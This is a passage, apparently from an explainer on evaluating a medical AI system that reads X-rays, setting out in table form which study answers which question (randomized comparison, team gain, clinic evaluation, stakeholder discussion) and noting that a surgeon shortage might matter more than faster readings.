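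| Do our doctors read X-rays better with it? | A randomized comparison of doctors with and without it | Whether the system would do better without them |
| Does a doctor improve on the system's own readings? | Team gain | Whether to keep a doctor for other reasons, such as accountability |
| Will it work here? | A sociotechnical evaluation in the clinic | Whether it would work elsewhere, or after an update |
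| Should we want faster X-ray readings at all? | Discussion among patients, staff and whoever pays | Whether the people consulted have judged well |

The clinic might find that the system reads X-rays very well, both alone and with doctors, but that patients still wait three months because there are too few surgeons. The money for the system might then do more good if spent on another surgeon.
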